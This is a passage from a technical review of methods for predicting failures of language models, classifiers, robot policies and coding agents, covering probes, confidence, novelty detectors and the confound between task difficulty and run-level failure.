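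Some errors may also lack the internal signal that other errors share. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. In one type of hallucination, the activations largely overlap with those of correct answers, and standard detectors fail. In another type, the activations form distinct clusters and the errors are easy to detect. A probe trained mostly on the easy type could look reliable but fail on a new subject where the other type is more common.

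There is also good evidence that predictors rely on shortcuts. That would explain why balanced labels and smaller probes gave better results on new data. Jafar and colleagues cite a study by Mishra and colleagues (2026) that rewrote medical questions in a different register and tested new medical specialties. Moving to a new collection of questions hurt performance more than either change, which suggests that a collection's quirks can matter more than its subject.

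The probes learn more than the wording of the questions. In the experiment by Jafar and colleagues, a predictor that used only the question's words scored at most 0.58 on medical questions and 0.55 on reading comprehension. The probes scored much higher on reading comprehension, but on medical questions the pooled probe with all its activations was not clearly better than this predictor.

A probe may also learn how hard a question is in general. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues predicted a model's errors from the activations of a different model that had read the same question. On standard tests, this worked about as well as using the model's own activations. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. A probe that detects difficulty is useful and may carry over to new subjects, but its success isn't evidence that a model has private knowledge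 of its own mistakes.

Cho and colleagues favour the wrong-direction explanation, partly because of the results on HaluEval. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, below chance, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The 0.99 shows that a probe can detect wrong answers in HaluEval, but it may do so through a feature specific to that dataset rather than a common sign of error. A reversed shortcut can also produce a score below chance. In the history example, if the second feature were one standard deviation lower for wrong answers in law, the history probe would score 0.38. Someone using such a probe on HaluEval could reverse its scores, but would need labels from HaluEval to know that they should.

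Error predictors can transfer to HaluEval in some settings. Bhandari and colleagues trained probes only on TriviaQA, and the probes reached 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval. The researchers tested them on the models' own answers and left out the passages that come with the questions, so the task was rather different even though the dataset was the same.

Several studies compare the directions that probes learn. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported that in two of three small models, the directions for science questions, school subjects and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles, with cosines below 0.15 (the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 at a right angle). The researchers concluded that models represent these kinds of correctness separately. They may have become more cautious since, because the paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than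 the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

The angle between two probes is a poor guide to transfer. The MNLI and TriviaQA probes of Kumaran and colleagues had a cosine of only 0.13, but one of them scored 0.934 on transfer. Two probes can give similar rankings with very different weights because many activations rise and fall together. Aligning directions is also not a complete remedy. Jafar and colleagues selected activations that separated errors in a consistent direction across medical collections, and this did no better than random selection.

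Shortcuts probably cause much of the performance loss when probes move between similar sources, where smaller probes, balanced labels and joint training all help. There may be no usable common signal for more distant tasks, such as medical questions and reading comprehension, where probes remained at chance even after training on several sources.

### Checking the steps of a calculation

When a model solves a problem in several steps, a predictor can check each step instead of the final answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied such a predictor for addition. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums of three-digit numbers and read its activations at the equals sign. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct result. If the two disagreed, the predictor flagged an error. This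 and several similar designs identified errors with more than 90% accuracy on data where half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers then applied the same probes to word problems, where the model writes a series of additions and each one depends on the text and the steps before it. Without any training on word problems, the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When asked to redo the flagged steps, the model corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and did not make any correct steps wrong.

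The verifier transfers successfully to a new context, but each step is still an addition in a fixed format, and the probe still reads the equals sign. The problems are longer, but each step is not much harder to check. This kind of verifier would have nothing to compare in a legal argument, because the steps have no correct first digit.

Transfer from general knowledge to mathematics appears to be harder. In a 2025 study described by Jafar and colleagues, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. The probes worked across several sets of knowledge questions but generalized less well to mathematics. This fits Orgad and colleagues' view that error detection depends on the skill involved.

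### Predicting errors from what a question demands

If much of what a probe learns is the difficulty of the question, it may be better to measure difficulty directly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates the demands of each question on 18 scales. These cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and complications such as how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with written descriptions and examples for every level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

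A language model rates the questions, so researchers can describe a new task on these scales before anyone has graded an answer to it. *Scales++* (2025), which uses most of the same scales to choose small sets of test questions, has GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 on each scale.

Zhou and colleagues start by collecting a model's graded answers to a large set of questions and using them to estimate the level it can handle on each scale. In a simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They would predict failure because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is 2. In practice, they get better predictions from a separate model that learns how all the demands together relate to success.

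In tests with 15 language models and 63 tasks, the approach predicted success on individual questions better than predictors based on text embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) or on fine-tuning a language model. Its advantage was greatest on new tasks and new benchmarks. The tests didn't include probes of the model's own activations, so it is unclear whether the approach or a probe would do better on a new subject.

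The method assumes that demands relate to success in the same way on old and new tasks. This is more plausible for reasoning and knowledge than for the quirks of a dataset. But Zhou and colleagues note that models can solve very hard mathematical problems and then fail at basic arithmetic, and such a failure is difficult to predict from demands alone. They include a scale for how unusual a question is, partly because models may do well on familiar questions only by having memorized them.

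Demands also describe only the question, so if a model answers the same question correctly once and incorrectly once, both attempts get the same prediction. A probe that reads the activations after each answer could in principle tell them apart. If a new task demands more than any question in the battery, the predictor also has to extrapolate beyond the demand levels at which anyone has graded the model.

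## Can low confidence or unfamiliarity reveal errors without failure labels?

Nearly all the predictors so far learned from records of the agent's failures. Two other signals don't need these records. One is the agent's confidence, meaning how strongly it favours its chosen answer over the alternatives. The other is unfamiliarity, meaning how much its current input differs from earlier ones. Both help find errors on inputs similar to the training data. But in new situations, confidence often stays high while accuracy falls, and unfamiliarity wrongly flags unusual runs that succeed.

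### When to decline an answer

In 1957, C. K. Chow studied when a machine that reads printed characters should refuse to read one. The rule now named after him compares two costs. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs d, the expected cost of answering input x is the probability of being wrong, so the machine should answer only if

P(wrong | x) < d.

If a misread address costs a parcel company 20 euros and having a person read it costs 1 euro, the machine should pass an address to a person whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%.

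Applying Chow's rule requires that probability, which engineers usually estimate from the classifier's own output. The classifier computes a raw score for each category, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest is the softmax confidence, which can be computed without failure labels. If the confidence is calibrated, an engineer can use one minus the confidence as the probability of error in Chow's rule.

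Often nobody can quantify how harmful an error is, so researchers rank the answers by confidence, drop the least confident ones and plot accuracy against coverage, the share of answers they keep. The household robot's 100 attempts at familiar tasks, 20 of which failed, give four points on such a curve.

| Attempts kept | Accuracy with a random ranking | Accuracy with the robot's predictor | Accuracy with an ideal ranking |
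|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90 | 80% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| 70 | 80% | 94.3% | 100% |
| 30 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

An ideal ranking drops every failure before any success. With overall accuracy a and coverage c, its accuracy on the remaining cases is a/c when c is larger than a, and 100% otherwise. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap. Here the gap is 2.2 points at 90% coverage and 5.7 points at 70%.

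The paper proves that the gap is no larger than a sum of several terms. One term comes from ambiguous inputs, some of which even the best classifier would get wrong. Others come from a classifier that is too weak for the task and from scores that put the answers in the wrong order. The remaining terms cover small test samples, imperfect training and distribution shift. In the paper's experiments on photographs, averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging changes the order of the answers.

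### Confidence under shift

Rabanser and Papernot studied distribution shift by distorting a simple artificial dataset, corrupting photographs with increasing severity, and testing a cancer detector on images from a hospital absent from its training data. Accuracy fell further below the ideal curve as the shift grew stronger. They describe the classifiers as becoming "over-confidently wrong".

Part of this widening would happen even if confidence ranked the answers as well as before, because a less accurate classifier makes more errors that the ranking must separate from correct answers. With a random ranking, the area between the actual and ideal curves is −a ln a, where a is the classifier's accuracy. That is 0.18 at 80% accuracy and 0.35 at 50%, although both rankings are equally useless. A fair comparison therefore has to account for differences in accuracy.

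Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) provide numbers for such a comparison in *Beyond Accuracy*. They took 16 image networks, half pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures, and trained a simple classifier on each network's features to recognize what such pictures show. They then added synthetic clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. The table gives averages over all the networks and four datasets. The last two columns are rough calculations from the average accuracy.

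| Pictures | Accuracy | Area between actual and ideal curve | The same area for a random ranking | Share of the way from ideal to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% |
| Clouds, grade 3 | 0.34 | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
| Clouds, grade 5 | 0.15 | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

Confidence does get worse at ranking the answers, but even under the heaviest clouds it is still better than chance.

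The study also measured a simpler quantity, the gain in accuracy from dropping the least confident 10% of predictions. It fell to about zero as the pictures got worse. Some of that fall is unavoidable too, since the largest possible gain is one ninth of the accuracy before dropping. This is 9.3 points on clean pictures but only 1.7 points under the heaviest clouds, where most predictions are wrong. However, low accuracy alone cannot explain why the gain became slightly negative for four of the networks, meaning that the predictions they dropped were right more often than the ones they kept.

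Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the networks pretrained on satellite pictures were overconfident because their features changed less when the pictures deteriorated, so the confidence of the classifier on top fell little. On pictures whose features had changed more than usual, about 14% of these networks' predictions were wrong with a confidence above 0.9, compared with 6% for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. The evidence is correlational, and one of the satellite networks had stable features but was the least overconfident of all. The corruptions were synthetic, so a real change of region or sensor might have a different effect.

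Rescaling the confidence with a standard correction fitted on clean pictures did not help. Under grade 3 clouds, the calibration error of the satellite networks went from 0.400 to 0.403.

### Rivals to softmax confidence

Many researchers have proposed scores to replace softmax confidence. Jaeger and colleagues compared a large set of them under several kinds of shift and found that softmax confidence was hard to beat. The ranking of the other scores depended heavily on the data. ConfidNet, a separate network trained to predict how confident a classifier should be, ranked first on shifted tissue images but twelfth on shifted wildlife photographs. Softmax confidence ranked second on the tissue images and fourth on the wildlife photographs.

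A more recent, small experiment in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) had a similar result. It compared ways of detecting the errors of one network trained to sort small photographs into ten categories. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.923. The distance between an image's features and the average for its predicted category, a simple measure of unfamiliarity, scored 0.822. A regression that combined this distance with two measures of confidence scored 0.881, worse than softmax confidence alone, possibly because the regression aims for accurate probabilities rather than a good ranking and had only 76 errors to learn from. All the images were clean, so the experiment covers only familiar conditions.

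Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, got more out of distances by adding labels. They start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which implies that the best possible score is p_right(x) / p_wrong(x). Here p_right describes how common input x is among the classifier's correct answers, and p_wrong how common it is among its errors. This agrees with Chow's rule, because

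P(right | x) / P(wrong | x) = [p_right(x) / p_wrong(x)] × [P(right) / P(wrong)].

The last factor is the same for every input, so both approaches rank the inputs identically.

Nobody knows the two densities, so Heng and Soh approximate them with distances. They sort the training examples into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. A new input scores high if its features are close to the first group and far from the second. They also use the margin, the difference between the classifier's two largest raw scores. Unlike softmax confidence, the margin ranks inputs in the same order however the raw scores are scaled.

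The table gives the normalized area between the actual and the ideal curve, where 0 is ideal and 1 is a random ranking. The image column averages results on ordinary photographs and on six test sets that mix them with sketches, unusual viewpoints, corrupted pictures and other changes. The text column covers product reviews under distribution shift.

| Score | Needs examples of errors | Images | Text |
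|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 0.387 | 0.401 |
| Margin | No | 0.200 | 0.410 |
| Distance to training examples | No | 0.474 | 0.711 |
| Distance to right versus wrong examples | Yes | 0.225 | 0.412 |
| The same, combined with the margin | Yes | 0.163 | 0.394 |

On images, unfamiliarity alone does worse than softmax confidence. Knowing which training examples the classifier got wrong cuts the unfamiliarity method's score by more than half (lower is better). Those examples are all ordinary photographs, yet they also help with sketches and corrupted pictures. But most of the improvement over softmax confidence comes from the margin, which needs no failure labels. On text, none of the alternatives makes much difference, and the best combination that Heng and Soh tried scored 0.387.

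### One graded outside domain

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) is an earlier attempt to repair confidence with a few labels. It used a model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and trained a second model, the calibrator, to predict the first model's errors. The calibrator learned from graded answers to questions from the original dataset and one outside dataset. The test mixed original questions with questions from a different outside dataset, for which the calibrator had seen no grades.

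With the calibrator, the model could answer 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when using its own confidence. At 90% accuracy, it could answer 29% with the calibrator. Kamath and colleagues also found that the outside questions were more useful for training the calibrator than for training the question-answering model, at every number of questions they tried.

A calibrator is a failure predictor, and this was early evidence that grades from one unfamiliar domain help in another. Later results suggest that the two domains have to be fairly similar. All the datasets in the 2020 experiment involve finding an answer in a passage. Jafar and colleagues found in 2026 that probes trained on several datasets of this kind worked well on another, but did no better than chance on medical questions.

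### Learning what success looks like

Confidence is harder to measure in robots because many policies output a movement without a probability. OpenVLA and π0-FAST do compute probabilities for their movement tokens, but these are weak predictors of failure. *SAFE* reports that four scores based on them had average AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Researchers have therefore turned to unfamiliarity as a sign of failure.

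A robot that learns by imitation trains on demonstrations that succeeded. When it drops an object or misses a grasp, it ends up in situations that those demonstrations rarely contain, such as a closed gripper with nothing in it. A detector that has learned what successful runs look like can raise an alarm at that point without having seen a failure. It still needs feedback, because somebody has to confirm that the runs it learns from were successful.

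Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built such a detector, FAIL-Detect, and tried several scores in it. One of them, random network distillation, uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, so it turns each input into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second trains on successful runs to reproduce those numbers. It reproduces them accurately for inputs like those it trained on and poorly for others, and the size of its error is the novelty score.

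The score that worked best most often uses a network that gradually transforms observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The score is the squared distance between a transformed observation and the centre of that distribution. Familiar observations end up at a typical distance from the centre, while unfamiliar ones tend to land further out.

For each score, Xu and colleagues recorded how it normally changes over a successful run, then set an alarm threshold that varies with time. A score that is normal while the robot folds a towel can therefore still set off an alarm while the robot reaches for the towel.

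The FAIL-Detect tests used policies that each perform a single task. In simulation, the new condition was a camera that jumped ten centimetres upwards during the run. On a real two-armed robot, it was a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula next to it, or a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, compared with 50% for guessing. These averages use the best-performing score in each setting, which an engineer could not pick in advance.

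In simulation, thresholds set from familiar runs still worked after the camera moved. On the real robot, they sometimes flagged most of the runs under new starting conditions, including nearly all the successful ones. Setting a new threshold from successful runs under the new conditions reduced these false alarms, but the owner would first need to collect those runs and confirm that they succeeded.

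Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so an alarm may have been reasonable. But an owner who only wants to know whether the towel will end up folded would still count the alarm as false. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the scores sometimes depended on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and little on the camera images.

### Requiring two signs at once

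Requiring a second sign of trouble can reduce false alarms. FIPER, the method from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned movements are also uncertain. It learns only from successful runs.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity by applying random network distillation to the policy's internal summary of the camera images. To measure uncertainty, it has the policy generate many possible plans for the next few movements from the same observation, then measures how scattered they are. It divides the possible positions into bins and computes the entropy, which is high when the plans spread evenly over many bins. FIPER uses entropy rather than variance because a robot that could equally well pick up the left or the right block produces two very different groups of plans, which makes the variance high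 although nothing is wrong. The entropy stays low in this case because two tight groups fill only a few bins.

Either score often spikes briefly, even in successful runs. FIPER therefore adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and compares both totals with thresholds set from 50 successful runs in simulation or 10 on a real robot.

The researchers tested FIPER on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. To cause failures, they changed things like the size of the blocks or the rope's starting position. The table compares FIPER's rule with one that raises an alarm when either sign is present. The three ways of setting the thresholds range from sensitive to cautious.

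| Thresholds | Both signs: failures flagged | Both signs: successes flagged | Either sign: failures flagged | Either sign: successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set separately for each step | 92% | 35% | 100% | 95% |
| Band around the average successful run | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
| One constant value | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |

FIPER's main results use the top row, where its balanced accuracy is 0.78. The score that worked best in FAIL-Detect reached 0.69 on the same tasks. FIPER's alarms came early, after 30% of the maximum run length on average. The researchers chose the threshold type and window length by performance on these same five tasks, so the results may be slightly inflated. FIPER also interrupts 35% of successful runs, which an owner would notice.

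The results for single tasks raise doubts about how much unfamiliarity contributes.

| Task | Unfamiliarity alone | Uncertainty alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a pretzel (real robot) | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

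In the three simulated tasks, the combination is hardly better than uncertainty alone, but it helps a little in the pretzel task and a lot in the chair task. Averaged over all tasks, both of FIPER's scores were higher in failures under familiar conditions than in successes under new ones, so they measure more than whether the conditions have changed. The scores of these two groups still overlap a good deal.

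### Unfamiliarity on new tasks

FAIL-Detect and FIPER both monitor policies that perform one task, and the new conditions are variations of that task. A general-purpose robot is harder to monitor because everything about a new task may be unfamiliar even when the robot performs it well. The comparison in *SAFE* covers this case, and the table gives average AUROC over its simulated tests.

| Score | Learns from failures | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
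|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Random network distillation | Yes | 0.746 | 0.660 |
| FAIL-Detect's best score | Yes | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Variation among sampled movements | No | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| *SAFE*'s own predictor (MLP) | Yes | 0.814 | 0.780 |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of features lies from the average, accounting for how much each feature normally varies and which ones vary together. On SimplerEnv, its score for detecting failures dropped from 0.884 on seen tasks to 0.528 on unseen ones, close to chance.

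To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also gave the methods in the first three rows failed runs, so these are not pure novelty detectors. They took each method's score for unfamiliarity with successes and subtracted its score for unfamiliarity with failures. These versions had more information than FAIL-Detect or FIPER and still lost 9 to 13 points on new tasks. This fits Huang and colleagues' objection that internal features also reflect how the scene looks. When the robot waters plants for the first time, its features may be far from those of all the dishwasher runs, good and bad. The difference between the two distances then has little to do with how the watering is going.

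The variation among sampled movements is a form of uncertainty, much like FIPER's second sign, and uses no failure labels. It predicts failures less accurately at first but loses almost no accuracy on new tasks, because it has learned nothing about the old tasks that could mislead it. In two of the four simulated tests, scores that compare planned movements with one another did slightly better on unseen tasks than *SAFE*'s predictor. Most of these scores require several plans at every step, which takes longer. Generating ten plans instead of one took π0 about 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long.

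### What each signal misses

A situation can be familiar or novel, and the agent can succeed or fail in it. The table shows how the signals respond to these four combinations for the household robot.

| Situation | Example | Unfamiliarity | Low confidence or uncertain movements | Alarm only if both are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, succeeds | Loads a white plate | No alarm | Usually no alarm | No alarm |
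| Familiar, fails | Drops a white plate | Missed until the failure itself looks unusual | Caught if the robot wavers beforehand | Usually missed or caught late |
| Novel, succeeds | Loads its first purple plate | False alarm | No alarm if its movements are steady | No alarm if its movements are steady |
| Novel, fails | Waters the wrong plant | Caught, but so is watering the right one | Missed if its movements are steady | Missed if its movements are steady |

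Novelty detectors catch some failures in familiar situations. For example, when a plate lies broken on the floor, the novelty score rises because the sight is unusual. But the scene was familiar until the plate slipped, so the alarm comes too late to save it.

Uncertainty works better for the purple plate, since the robot can be steady in an unfamiliar situation. It works less well in the last row. Lehmann and colleagues found more confident errors as image quality worsened, so low uncertainty is least reassuring far from the training data.

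Requiring both signs removes many false alarms, but it also misses every failure that lacks one of them. FIPER still flagged 92% of the failures in its tests, which suggests that most of them showed both signs. A robot that confidently misunderstands its instructions may not.

The self-driving car that mistakes an ambulance for an ordinary vehicle belongs in the second row, because its input looks familiar and its confidence is high. Neither signal would reveal the mistake, even with different thresholds. Only a label from somebody who saw the car fail to pull over can reveal such a blind spot.

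## Does a high score on unseen tasks show that the predictor sees failure coming?

A high score doesn't necessarily show this, because a predictor can rank failures above successes just by recognizing hard tasks, including tasks from which it has no labels. But to decide whether to stop the robot halfway through watering the plants, the owner needs to know whether this attempt is going worse than other attempts at the same task. Several 2026 studies separated these two abilities in software agents and found that most of what looked like failure prediction was recognition of hard tasks, especially early in a run.

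### Two tasks from Django

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software that coding agents try to fix. One agent attempted two tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that ignores the runs could give every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9.

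There are ten failures and ten successes, so the AUROC depends on 100 pairs.

| Failure from | Success from | Pairs | Ranked correctly (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second task | First task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| First task | Second task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| First task | First task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Second task | Second task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |

The total is 90, which gives an AUROC of 0.900. Within each task the AUROC is 0.500, because all ten attempts have the same score.

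In general,

AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks),

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. Here w is 18%. If every task had the same mix of failures and successes, w would be 1 divided by the number of tasks, so it shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows. It shrinks further when an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, since those tasks contribute no same-task pairs. And if the agent attempts each task only once, w is zero. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that no AUROC from such a test, however high, can show by itself that a predictor has learned anything about the individual run.

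### Comparing attempts at the same task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used public records of agents that had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. One collection has 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, another has 67,074 by a Qwen model, and a third has 6,834 runs by 17 models on assistant tasks in ten domains. To study internal activations, they added runs by two models that had each attempted 500 coding tasks ten times. They counted two runs as the same task only if the same model had made both, so more than 99.93% of the pairs of runs used to compute a pooled AUROC compare different tasks or different models.

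The table shows the researchers' results for the Llama runs. The predictor uses only the first few turns of a run, where a turn is one step by the agent, and they tested it on tasks that were not in its training data.

| Information used | AUROC, all runs pooled | AUROC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
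| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Difficulty of the task only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The last row is a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often the model's other attempts at that task failed. Nobody has this information for a new task, but there are other clues to difficulty. In the collection of assistant tasks, the benchmark's difficulty ratings and subject areas gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826 before the run started. Predictors that used the run scored 0.73 to 0.75 on the same measure, and only 0.50 to 0.54 within tasks.

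Monitors built by other groups did no better. One, EarlyEval, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on the Qwen runs before the agent had acted, when the monitor could only be judging the task. Within tasks, its variants scored between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps. Probes of the models' activations averaged about 0.51. These tests can't rule out a weak signal, but for one of the two probed models they do rule out a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or higher.

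Bulut found the same issue in mathematical reasoning, using 128 problems that a model had attempted 256 times each. A probe of the model's activations after four tokens of its answer had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to a published result. When comparing attempts at the same problem, the probe scored 0.496, about chance. A new probe trained specifically for that comparison reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, so the activations contained a little information about the individual attempt.

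In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) studied a benchmark where each of seven models had attempted each coding task once. They had no repeated runs, so they compared pairs of different models on the same task. Their predictors ranked the pairs fairly well when the weaker model had failed, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.69, but scored only 0.42 when the stronger model had failed. The predictors had apparently learned to recognize which model was running. Assunção also co-wrote the study with the Django example, so the two studies are not fully independent, but Bulut reached a similar conclusion separately.

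In the real-robot test of *SAFE*, every task had as many failures as successes, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't have inflated the AUROC of 0.64 on new tasks. The simulated tests did not balance outcomes this way, so their higher scores may partly reflect those differences.

### What difficulty is good for

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to find out how accurate an early warning would have to be. The goal was to solve as many different tasks as possible. They simulated monitors of varying accuracy that could stop a run after five turns, and added them to a strategy that already chose promising tasks first. Stopping runs began to help when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. Existing early monitors score 0.50 to 0.55. On the Qwen runs, even a perfect monitor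 made no difference at budgets between 2 and 10 million tokens. A likely reason is that an agent with a small budget rarely begins a run worth stopping if it starts with the easiest tasks.

Knowing which tasks were easy helped a lot more. With a limit of 2 million tokens, one model solved 53 tasks when the strategy took them in turn and 162 when it chose among them using another model's success rates. Knowing the model's own success rates perfectly would have raised this only to 173. The strategy also used the average number of tokens each task took, which an engineer wouldn't know in advance, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

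A predictor that only recognizes hard tasks is still useful. If it predicts that the robot will probably fail to water the plants, the owner can water them herself and send the robot to load the dishwasher. But using the same score to interrupt the robot while it is watering them well would be a mistake.

The cause of a failure also determines what to do about it. According to Shi and Assunção, a hard task calls for a human, a weak model for a stronger one, and a bad run for another try. Their example is a model that solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, where both kinds are equally common. Nine in ten of its failures are on hard tasks, where a retry works only 10% of the time. A predictor of difficulty never flags the failures on easy tasks, where a retry works 90% of the time.

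Some evidence suggests that stopping runs early has practical benefits. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same coding task, and allowed no alarms in the first 20 steps. With a threshold meant to stop only 5% of successful runs, the monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models, three of which were absent from its training data. On the model whose runs it was trained on, it saved 20.4%, compared with 11.4% for a rule that only counted steps.

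But stopping runs on hard tasks also saves tokens, so the savings don't show how well the monitor recognizes bad runs. Restarts are a better test. When Wang and colleagues stopped more runs and restarted each one from scratch, the success rate rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%. The threshold was also meant to stop a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, so the restarts did little more than make up for those. Letting the agent reuse code from the interrupted run raised the success rate to 71.8%.

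Interventions can also do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) describes an agent that immediately answered a question about Cantonese slang correctly. A monitor then intervened three times, and the agent changed its answer to a wrong one. In that batch of runs, interventions turned 11 successes into failures and 7 failures into successes.

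### Why Precog-RM does better

*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) seems to contradict all this. Its predictor, Precog-RM, separates successful from failed runs of the same held-out task with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

It first converts every action by the agent, and every response from its environment, into a list of numbers. A small network then condenses the whole run into one list, z. To judge the run, Precog-RM needs other runs of the same task with known outcomes. It averages the lists for the successful runs to get c_success, does the same for the failed runs to get c_failure, and compares distances:

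P(failure) = exp(−|z − c_failure|) / (exp(−|z − c_failure|) + exp(−|z − c_success|)).

Training repeats this procedure on many tasks and adjusts the network so that runs of the same task end up close together if they had the same outcome.

Gill and colleagues tested the predictor on customer service, the use of software functions and medical diagnosis. The table gives within-task AUROC on tasks that the network had not trained on. The first column shows the range across three agents, and the others show averages.

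| Benchmark | About 33 labelled runs of the test task | Four successes and four failures | The same eight runs, network trained only on other benchmarks | The same eight runs, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.93–0.95 | 0.923 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.829 |
| Software functions | 0.87–0.92 | 0.879 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.807 |
| Medical diagnosis | 0.78–0.87 | 0.793 | 0.62 | 0.678 |

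These tasks are new to the network, but Precog-RM still receives feedback on them, so they don't count as unseen situations here. The last column shows how much that feedback contributes. Even with random weights in the network, comparing a run with eight labelled runs of the same task gives an AUROC of 0.83 in customer service. For watering plants, the owner would have to see the robot both succeed and fail at least once before the method could score a new attempt. With one successful run and one failed run, Precog-RM's average AUROC in customer service was 0.871.

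Gill and colleagues also discarded tasks where a trial batch of ten runs had all succeeded or all failed, and tested only on tasks with at least five successes and five failures. Comparing runs within a task requires both outcomes, but this means the results don't cover tasks that the agent always fails, which may be common when it tries something new. In the repeated coding and assistant runs studied by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, only 22% to 41% of model-task combinations had both outcomes.

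The third difference is that these scores are for complete runs. A version of Precog-RM trained on partial runs could stop 45% of customer service runs early with 84% accuracy, saving a fifth of the steps. In medical diagnosis, it performed near chance.

What the network learned carried over to new agents but not to new benchmarks. Its average AUROC was 0.795 when it was trained on runs by one agent and tested on another, 0.835 when it was trained on two other agents, and about 0.86 when its training included the agent being tested. But the trained network did worse than the untrained one in every test on a new benchmark, and Gill and colleagues advise against using it in a domain missing from its training.

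### How late the signal appears

Sometimes there is little to detect early on because the agent hasn't yet settled on an approach. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied five models that search the web to answer difficult questions. They asked each model to state its confidence, from 0 to 100, at every step. The confidence stated at the end of a run predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals they tested exceeded 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70.

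Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. To answer one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for schools with a Nobel laureate, and found the right man only when it combined these clues. Its early confidence of 65% to 70% referred to searches it soon abandoned. On that benchmark, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs.

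The change of direction matters even among questions of similar difficulty. Li and colleagues sorted one model's questions into hard, medium and easy groups. Across the three groups, the AUROC of the model's confidence was between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last change of direction, and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it. A live monitor can't use this directly, because no one can tell which change is the last until the model has finished.

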